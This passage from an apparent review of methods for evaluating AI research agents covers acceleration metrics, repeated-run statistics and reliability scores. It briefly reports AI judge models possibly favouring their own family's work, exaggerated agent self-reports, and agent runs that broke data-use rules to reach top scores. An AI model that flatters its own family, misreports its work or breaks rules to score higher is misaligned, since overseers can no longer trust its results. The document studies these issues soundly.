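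- At AL3, "collaborates", a researcher has Claude write the program that removes duplicates, checks it, then tells Claude which models to train.
- At AL4, "leads", she asks whether duplicates harm the model, and Claude does most of the project while she supervises.
- At AL5, Claude notices the duplicates itself, decides that they are worth investigating, tests a solution and puts it into use.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic classified 26% of the work as AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

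The increase is striking, but a cut-off can exaggerate a gradual change. If Claude's share of a task rose only slightly, from just under "most" to just over it, the whole task could move from AL3 to AL4. The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. But people still supervise the AL4 work, which would make the speedup smaller, and Claude helps with most of the rest, which would make it larger.

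The grading is not independent either. Claude models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. They may favour work by Claude models, as some judge models seem to favour work by their own family. An exaggerated account of what an agent did could also mislead any rater. Anthropic could check the ratings by having outsiders rate a random sample of the same records.

Staff surveys aren't an easy alternative to logs and records. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR added that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

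### OpenAI's record of successes and interventions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. For example, a 60% success rate in that group would mean that agents completed fewer than 30% of the tasks unaided.

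An intervention could be a rescue from a serious mistake or a short clarification of a vague request, so the count alone doesn't show how much help the agents needed. The success rates also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 50 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 50/70, or 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

A larger difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose a researcher gives an agent the 40 easiest of her 100 tasks, and it succeeds at 80% of them. A better agent succeeds at 90% of the same tasks, so she also gives it 40 harder ones, and it succeeds at half of those. The recorded success rate falls from 80% to 70%, although the second agent is better. Sorting tasks by length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

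The records also contain little evidence about work that people keep for themselves. OpenAI reports that high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of its agents' output. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, where people usually decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. People may prefer to choose research questions themselves, so neither finding shows that agents can't choose good ones. To find out whether agents can, an evaluator has to give them this work deliberately.

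### The missing comparison without AI

Usage can grow without research getting faster. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too, which would allow more experiments even without agents. Over the same period, researchers asked fewer questions in one of its main technical help channels. This decline is better evidence that researchers find the agents useful, because nobody had to grade anything, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

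METR has studied this question from inside Anthropic. According to a summary on the blog thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate compares two periods rather than similar teams with and without AI, so attributing the increase to AI depends on judgement about what else changed. Outsiders can check little of that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

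A company could get a more direct answer with an experiment on its own work. Researchers would list their tasks, and a random draw would then decide which ones they could use agents for. People who didn't know the result of the draw would grade the finished work, and the company would record the time spent on each task, including supervision. The tasks would still be real, but researchers could no longer reserve the easy ones for the agents. The experiment would be hard to run for projects that last months. It would also measure the speed of single tasks, not of the whole company, where a shortage of computing power might cancel out some of the gain.

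## Repeated runs and statistical uncertainty

Most of the results described so far come from one to three runs per task. An agent that repeats a task with the same instructions, harness and budget usually does something slightly different and may get a different score. An evaluator therefore has to work out how much of a result is due to chance.

### Why identical runs differ

The most obvious reason that repeated runs differ is sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make every run the same.

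In practice it doesn't, because computers round numbers. A common format called bfloat16 can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. If a computer adds 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adds 1, the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, the total rounds back to 1 each time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to show that the order of addition matters. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together.

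Such errors can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is most probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, while in another "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a short mathematics test at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across twelve hardware settings. The variation disappeared with more precise 32-bit numbers.

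People who use a hosted model can't control these settings. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different text when run alone than when batched with other requests. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation to batch sizes that change with demand. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that the provider can also change the software behind a model's name at any time.

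Small differences between runs grow because each action affects what the agent sees next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

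### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task. Their averages are equal, but pass@k and pass^k tell them apart:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 (at least one of five runs succeeds) | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4^5 = 0.99 |
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 0.60 | 0.6^5 = 0.08 |

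Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to evaluate computer programs. A programmer can generate many versions and keep one that passes the tests, so a single success is enough. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent has to treat every customer correctly. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was about 25%. With the same average, pass^8 would have been 61% for an agent like A and 2% for one like B.

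A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can recognize the successful run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, interpret pass@k as the best of *k* attempts, picked by someone who already knows the tests. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one program each, and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick from 100 programs. When they instead picked the program with the highest average token probability, the model solved 44.5%. Research tasks without a verifier are more like this last case.

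To estimate either measure, the evaluator runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The first fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. If agent B solves a task in three of five runs, one of the ten possible pairs of runs contains two failures and three contain two successes, so the estimates are 0.9 for pass@2 and 0.3 for pass^2. The evaluator then averages each estimate over all tasks.

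The formulas with combinations are unbiased, meaning that they give the true values on average. With five runs per task, substituting the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, for *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k* would give B an average pass@2 of 0.79 and an average pass^2 of 0.41, although the true values are 0.84 and 0.36. Using the overall average success rate for *p* is a much worse mistake, because it would give agent A a pass@5 of 0.99 instead of 0.60.

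An unbiased estimate of pass@*k* can still be noisy. With five runs and *k* = 5, for example, each task contributes either 0 or 1. To reduce this noise, Chen, Tworek and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem to estimate pass@*k* for *k* up to 100.

### Differences between tasks and between runs

The *standard error* of an average score is the typical size of its random error. About 95% of the time, the true average lies within roughly two standard errors of the measured one. Its square, for *T* tasks with *K* runs each, is

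(between-task variance + within-task variance / *K*) / *T*.

The between-task variance measures how much the agent's true success rate varies across tasks, and the within-task variance measures how much its results vary across runs of the same task. When each run scores 0 or 1, a task with success rate *p* has a within-task variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the formula uses the average of this variance over all tasks.

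For the two agents on 15 tasks, this gives:

| | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Standard error, one run per task | Standard error, five runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.24 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.126 | 0.057 |

Repeating the runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty in A's average, because A gets the same result on a task every time. That average is uncertain only because another 15 tasks might include more or fewer that A can solve. B's uncertainty comes entirely from random variation between runs of the same task, so running each task five times cuts the standard error by more than half. The best division of a budget between tasks and runs therefore depends on the agent, as a later section explains.

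One run per task wouldn't distinguish agent A from agent B, since each would solve about nine of the 15 tasks. Two runs per task almost certainly would, because A would get the same result both times on every task, while B would succeed once and fail once on about seven of the 15 (48%).

A common error is to treat 15 tasks with five runs each as 75 independent results. This gives a standard error of 0.057 for both agents, which is right for B but less than half the correct value for A.

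The formula also assumes that the evaluator wants to generalize to other tasks of the same kind. If she cares only about these 15, she can drop the between-task variance, and A's standard error falls to zero. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can improve themselves, reports standard errors of this narrower kind. The average task score of one agent, EvoScientist, rose from 0.5053 to 0.5090 after a round of self-improvement. The standard errors of the two scores, 0.0058 and 0.0035, combine to 0.0068 for the difference. The gain of 0.0037 is only about half that, so it could easily be luck even on the benchmark's own tasks, and it is even weaker evidence of improvement on other tasks.

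Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation between runs, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. If agent B became fully deterministic, it would always solve some tasks and never solve others, as A does. Its variance would then come from differences between tasks, which repeated runs can't reduce. A lower temperature can also change the average. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point at both temperatures.

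### Related tasks

Tasks that share a paper, a dataset or software are not independent either. Suppose the 15 tasks come from five papers, three from each, and agent A solves either all three tasks from a paper or none. The evaluator has in effect tested five independent tasks, so A's standard error is √(0.24/5) = 0.219, not 0.126.

For such cases Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors. To compute one, the evaluator takes every two tasks in the same group and multiplies their deviations from the overall average. She adds up these products, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by the square of the total number of tasks, and adds the result to the square of the usual standard error. The square root of this total is the clustered standard error. If an agent tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading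 test with several questions about each passage, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The groups in PostTrainBench overlap because its 28 combinations reuse the same base models and tests. An evaluator who treated them as unrelated tasks would probably underestimate the uncertainty. Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are only a few groups, as with the five papers.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

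When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Suppose agent A solves nine of the 15 tasks, and a new version solves the same nine and three more. If she treats the two averages as independent, the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.16. If she subtracts the old score from the new one for each task, she gets three ones and twelve zeros, and the standard error falls to about 0.11.

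Pairing works because it removes the variation in difficulty that affects both agents. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, the variance of the paired difference is (1 − *r*) times that of the unpaired difference. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half. Pairing doesn't help with agent B, for which every task is equally hard. To compare B with another agent more precisely, the evaluator needs more runs or more tasks.

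Fifteen tasks are also too few to rely on the standard error alone. In the example, the two versions get different results on three tasks, and the new version does better on all three. If each version were equally likely to do better on such a task, one or the other would do better on all three a quarter of the time, so the evidence for the new version is weak.

An evaluator with several runs per task can compare two agents using the method in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026). The evaluator randomly draws as many tasks as the original set contains, with replacement, and keeps all of both agents' runs on each task drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the difference between the agents and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Keeping each task's runs together avoids treating them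 as independent evidence.

Comparing many agents requires more caution because some differences will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. After a correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Repeated graded scores

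The formula for the standard error also works for rubric scores and other graded results, but the evaluator needs different measures of the best and worst cases. Suppose agent A scores 0.6 in all five runs of a rubric-graded task, while agent B scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Both average 0.6, but B's standard deviation is 0.32 and its worst score is 0.1.

The worst of *k* runs extends pass^k to graded scores, and the best of *k* extends pass@k. For *k* = 2, averaging the lower score from each of B's ten pairs of runs gives 0.41, and averaging the higher score gives 0.79. If every score were 0 or 1, the same procedure would give the estimates for pass^2 and pass@2 above.

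The worst score tends to fall as runs are added, so the worst of three runs is not comparable with the worst of ten. A lower quantile, such as the score that an agent falls below in 10% of runs, doesn't have this problem but takes many runs to estimate. With five runs, there is a 59% chance that none scores below that level. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting such tail scores as well as averages. Some of the spread in rubric scores comes from the judge model.

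In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in one run of a task and 0.10 in another. Claude Opus's best score on the same task was also 0.80, so comparing only their best runs would have hidden Qwen's low score. *SaaS-Bench* reports the greatest variation on tasks that involve several applications, and attributes it to early choices whose effects compound.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured the spread much more precisely on a machine-learning task. The agent receives a program that predicts which US flights will leave late and can run 40 experiments to improve it. The score is the chance that the finished model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.715, and the agents' models typically score about 0.74.

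They paired three harnesses with two models each, and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times. Scores from identical runs of a typical agent had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst agents differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two agents on three runs each, the weaker agent scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Scores varied mainly because the agents wrote different programs in different runs. Retraining the same program changed the score by only about 0.0002, so little of the variation came from scoring or retraining.

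Repeated runs were still useful for getting a better model. Choosing the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081. The choice has to exclude runs that broke the data-use rules, because the ten such runs among the 312 included the seven highest scores. On flights from the following year, the models kept only about a third of their gain over the starting program.

### How much current agents vary

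Recent agents range from close to A to much closer to B. The table shows two agents, each run five times on the same tasks:

| | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 computer-use tasks | 42 | 2 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GLM-5.1, 32 coding tasks | 15 | 16 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The first row comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), which used low reasoning effort, and the second from *AgentLens* (2026). The tasks differ, so the table doesn't show that Astra is generally steadier than GLM-5.1. *AgentLens* chose a mid-range model to expose the variation.

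GLM-5.1's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, even though half of its tasks gave mixed results. Luck on different tasks mostly cancels out in the total, so a stable total doesn't show that the agent is consistent on any particular task. *ReFold* (2026), which compares ways of condensing what an agent has done so far, found the same pattern on 50 tasks. One agent solved 37 tasks in its first run and 39 in its second, but it failed three it had solved before and solved five new ones. In six of the seven settings, the totals differed by at most three between runs. In the other, which ran closest to the limit of the model's working memory, the total rose from 17 to 25.

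Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest of these measurements, with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They paired three open models with two harnesses, tested each pair at two temperatures, and ran the full set ten times in every configuration. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. These are 2025 models, and stronger ones may vary less.

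In one configuration, the score averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points for an agent like B, which has the same chance of success on every task, and zero for an agent like A. By the variance formula, about half of the tested agent's variance was within tasks and half was between them.

Scores on smaller test sets vary more between runs. When *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated the same trained model twice, most benchmark scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but the score on a 50-task finance benchmark changed by about 11. Scores near the maximum have little room to vary. *VISTA* (2026) reports three scores between 98.9 and 99.2 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, but the same system's success rate on another set of games varied between 60.6% and 64.7%.

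Much less data of this kind exists for long research tasks because each run is expensive. In *Automating ML for Science*, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by an average of 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6% in twelve-hour runs on 20 benchmarks. The paper does not rank the models by these averages because long runs vary so much. One benchmark, on electrical power networks, contributed 3.2 percentage points of Opus's average, so a less successful run on it could have put Sonnet ahead.

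The usual three runs are also too few to measure how much scores vary between runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimization problems, rightly reports the standard deviation of three runs only as a description of those runs, not as a confidence interval.

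### What one run can show

One run on each of many tasks can give a reasonable estimate of the average and its standard error, because the spread of the scores already includes both kinds of variance. With 500 independent tasks and a success rate near 34%, the standard error is about 2 points. But the evaluator can't tell from these runs whether the agent is more like A or B, so she can't estimate pass@5 or pass^5. She also can't trust a gain of 2 or 3 points over another agent that ran only once on each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs for several of the reliability measures in the next section.

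A single successful run shows that the agent can do the task, provided the grading was correct and the agent didn't cheat. It gives little information about how often the agent would succeed, since at 95% confidence the success rate could be as low as 5%. Similarly, a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

Even three failed runs are weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. Astra failed all three runs of the strontium task in FrontierPhysics, but its true success rate could still be as high as 63%. Epoch AI recorded a hundred extra failures for GPT-5 on each of ten mathematics problems, which is far stronger evidence because it means the success rate on each problem is probably no higher than about 3%.

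Kirgis and colleagues could use the logs to explain why their agents' two papers were weak. But each paper came from a single run, so the rejections don't show how often the same agent would make the same mistakes.

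## Measuring reliability separately from success

Agent A from the previous section always solves the same 60% of its tasks, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task. pass^*k* tells them apart, but it also rises when an agent simply succeeds more often. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure how an agent behaves regardless of its success rate. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

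- *Consistency* means that the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- *Robustness* means that it still works when the wording, tools or data formats change.
- *Predictability* means that its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- *Safety* means that its failures do limited harm.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions an agent will meet. They offer twelve metrics as a working substitute, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

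### Consistency

To measure *outcome consistency*, the evaluator runs each task *K* times, calculates the success rate *p* for each task, and averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Agent A scores 1, because *p* is either 0 or 1 on every task. Agent B scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The score equals 1 minus twice the probability that two runs of the same task have different outcomes, and for B that probability is 48%.

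An agent that always fails also scores 1, since (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. This matters for hard research tasks. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, agents running DeepSeek and Gemini had steadier outcomes than the two leading agents because they failed most tasks every time. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a sharp gap between capability and reliability in a GPT-5 agent, which improved on the supplied baseline in only 1 of 15 evaluations but beat a published solution in a single run. If the 15 evaluations were three runs on each of the benchmark's five projects, the agent's outcome consistency would be 0.82, mostly because it failed consistently.

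The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs. Chance moves the observed success rate above or below the true one, and because the formula uses a square, these errors raise the score on average. The observed rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, and doubling the rate quadruples its variance, so the estimate is too high by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* on average. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 4 × 0.25/5 = 0.2 on average. B scores 0.23 instead of 0.04, while A still scores 1. If *C* is the average score over all tasks, (*KC* − 1)/(*K* − 1) removes the bias. For the agent that succeeds half the time, this gives (5 × 0.2 − 1)/4 = 0.

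Outcome consistency also isn't fully independent of success, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent with an average success rate of *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0 when *a* is 50% and 0.64 when it is 90%. If an agent like B improved from 20% to 50% on every task, its consistency would fall from 0.36 to 0. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate next to this score.

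Three other metrics describe how the agent works. The first two compare every pair of runs on a task. The first compares how often the agent used each type of action, and equals 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The second compares the order of actions, and equals 1 minus the average share of steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. If one run is "search, read, edit, test" and another is "read, search, edit, test", the first metric is 1 and the second is 0.5, because two of the four steps need replacing.

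The last metric, resource consistency, is e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of the agent's use of a resource divided by its mean use, averaged over resources such as money and time. If the standard deviation is on average a fifth of the mean, the score is 0.82.

### Robustness

A robustness score is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that solves 60% of tasks with the original instructions and 45% with reworded ones scores 0.75. Because the ratio uses only totals, an agent that fails ten tasks it previously solved and solves ten it previously failed still scores 1.

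Rabanser and colleagues tested robustness to changes in wording, changes in the environment, and faults. For wording, they had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. For the environment, they renamed data fields and changed date formats. For faults, they made tools fail at random, for example by timing out.

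The fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate per tool call suggests because, according to the published outline, the code retries a faulty call up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so all three fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. If the code works as outlined, the agent sees a fault in about 2% of its calls and has about a one-in-three chance of seeing any in a run with 20 calls.

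### Predictability

After each task, the agent reads its own log and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. *Calibration* is how well these ratings match the actual success rate, so that an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. In this invented example, three agents each solve the first three of five tasks:

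| Task | Outcome | Agent C's confidence | Agent D's confidence | Agent E's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | Success | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | Success | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | Failure | 60% | 85% | 10% |
| 5 | Failure | 60% | 85% | 10% |
| **Calibration** | | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| **Discrimination** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Brier-based score** | | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

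To calculate calibration, the evaluator groups the tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracts the average gap, weighted by group size, from 1. For agent D, the gaps are 0.05 on three tasks and 0.85 on two, so the score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85) = 0.63. To calculate discrimination, the evaluator pairs each success with each failure and finds the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The third metric is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

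Agent C has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Its user knows that 40% of its answers are wrong but not which ones. Agent D has perfect discrimination but is badly overconfident. It may still be more useful than C, because a user who has seen its past results can accept answers with stated confidence above 90% and check the rest. Agent E does well on both calibration and discrimination.

The Brier-based score reflects both qualities, and Rabanser and colleagues use it as their only measure of predictability. It ranks C above D, but it also depends on the success rate. An agent like C that solved 90% of its tasks and always reported 90% confidence would score 0.91 without being any better than C at recognizing its failures.

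### Why safety stays out of the average

For safety, GPT-4o reads each log and looks for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each task that has one, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. The two combine into a safety score of

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × their average severity).

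The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, and robustness gives equal weight to the three kinds of change. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because rare disasters would barely affect an average. Suppose an agent does the most serious kind of harm in 1% of its tasks and none in the others. Its safety score is 0.99, so if safety were a fourth component, the agent's overall score would be only 0.0025 lower than that of an otherwise identical harmless agent.

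The safety score alone has the same weakness, since an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99. Readers therefore need the frequency and severity of violations separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a firmer rule for banks, under which an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no reliability profile, however good its average performance.

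### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

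Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The four dimensions developed differently:

- **Consistency.** Outcome consistency was low for all models. Agents chose similar types of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.
- **Robustness.** Most models scored close to the maximum for faults and changed data formats. Rewording still caused large drops for several models on GAIA, but did less damage to most leading models on τ-bench.
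- **Predictability.** Calibration improved noticeably, above all in Claude models, though every agent remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- **Safety.** Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

Even the improved discrimination on τ-bench was of little practical use. Keeping only the most confident answers would have raised the success rate modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and not at all for the other models.

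Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time, which is how Rabanser and colleagues explain why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

The overall score grew slowly partly because robustness to faults and robustness to data formats together make up two ninths of it, and most models had little room to improve on either. The low outcome consistency and the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA are better evidence of a lasting problem.

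Neither benchmark consists of research tasks, and each agent used only one harness per benchmark. Running the agents at temperature 0 may also make them look more consistent than they are in normal use. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Errors in the benchmark affect reliability scores too. Almost all agents had better predictability scores on the 26 sound tasks than on the full 50, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

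### Is reliability just capability?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. But they argue that current agents are far from always succeeding on realistic tasks, and that evaluators keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve. When agents sometimes fail, a developer can investigate and guard against the failures of an agent like A more easily than those of an agent like B.

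This reply is convincing for research, where success rates are still low. It is weaker for easy tasks, because outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.81 when the success rate is 95%. Whether the remaining failures matter depends on how the agent is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when working on its own.

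Critics can also object that the choice of metrics and weights is subjective. Rabanser and colleagues concede this, and advise users to choose weights that suit their purpose and to look at the individual metrics instead of relying on the total. This advice is sensible for a company choosing an agent for one job, but it also lets a developer pick weights that favour its own product. A published comparison should therefore fix the weights before anyone sees the results.

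### Which differences matter in research

Some of the metrics are also unsuitable for some purposes. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, and they suggest leaving out the consistency of actions where users value exploration. Research is often such a case. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three runs of a team of agents pursued different ideas, such as changing the batch size in one and the learning rates in another, and finished with almost the same result (0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795). A low score for consistency in the order of actions would not mean that these runs had done badly.

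*Automating ML for Science* values the best run over consistency. Gains from routine engineering, such as switching to a stronger model, reappeared reliably in repeated runs, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more. An evaluator who rewarded consistency might therefore favour agents that never try anything difficult.

Pan and colleagues' definition of reliable reasoning requires that repeated runs not contradict one another when the system claims to be certain. They count it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognizes that its evidence is incomplete and declines to draw a conclusion.

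An evaluator could apply this idea by running a whole research project several times and comparing the conclusion, the estimated effect and the stated confidence, while ignoring differences in method that don't affect them. This combination is a proposal, not an established measure. Here are five invented runs of the project on duplicate documents:

| Run | Trains both models for the same number of | Do duplicates harm the model? | Reduction in loss without duplicates | Confidence |
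|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps | Yes | 0.05 | 90% |
| 2 | Steps | Yes | 0.04 | 90% |
| 3 | Steps | Yes | 0.06 | 80% |
| 4 | Passes through the text | No | 0.00 | 90% |
| 5 | Passes through the text | No | −0.01 | 80% |

The evaluator counts how many pairs of runs agree on the conclusion, which here is four out of ten. Over many yes-or-no questions, she can use the formula above to convert the share of disagreeing pairs into an outcome consistency score.

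She compares the spread of the estimated effect across runs with the uncertainty that each run reports. The five estimates have a standard deviation of 0.031. If each run reports a standard error of 0.01, that figure understates the real uncertainty by a factor of about three, because it ignores how the estimate would change with another reasonable method.

The agent is overconfident on this question, even though nobody knows the right answer. At most three of its five conclusions (60%) can be correct, but its average confidence is 86%, which is at least 26 percentage points too high. This test can show overconfidence but can't rule it out, since five runs that agree could all be wrong.

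The disagreement in this example comes from how the amount of training was set. The cleaned text is shorter, so the same number of passes gives the second model less training. If each run's conclusion had included this condition, the conclusions would not have contradicted each other. The evaluator therefore has to check that the runs address the same question before comparing their conclusions.

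### Studies that repeat whole analyses

Several studies from 2026 have tested parts of this proposal, mostly on data analysis. The closest is Liu's *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026). Four agents received simulated monthly returns of an investment and eight possible predictors. They built a forecasting model, judged whether it would beat the historical average, and stated a probability that it would. Because the data were simulated, Liu knew which samples contained a real signal.

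| Agent | Two runs disagree | Stated probability, if the agent predicts a win | Actual share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 54% | 8% |

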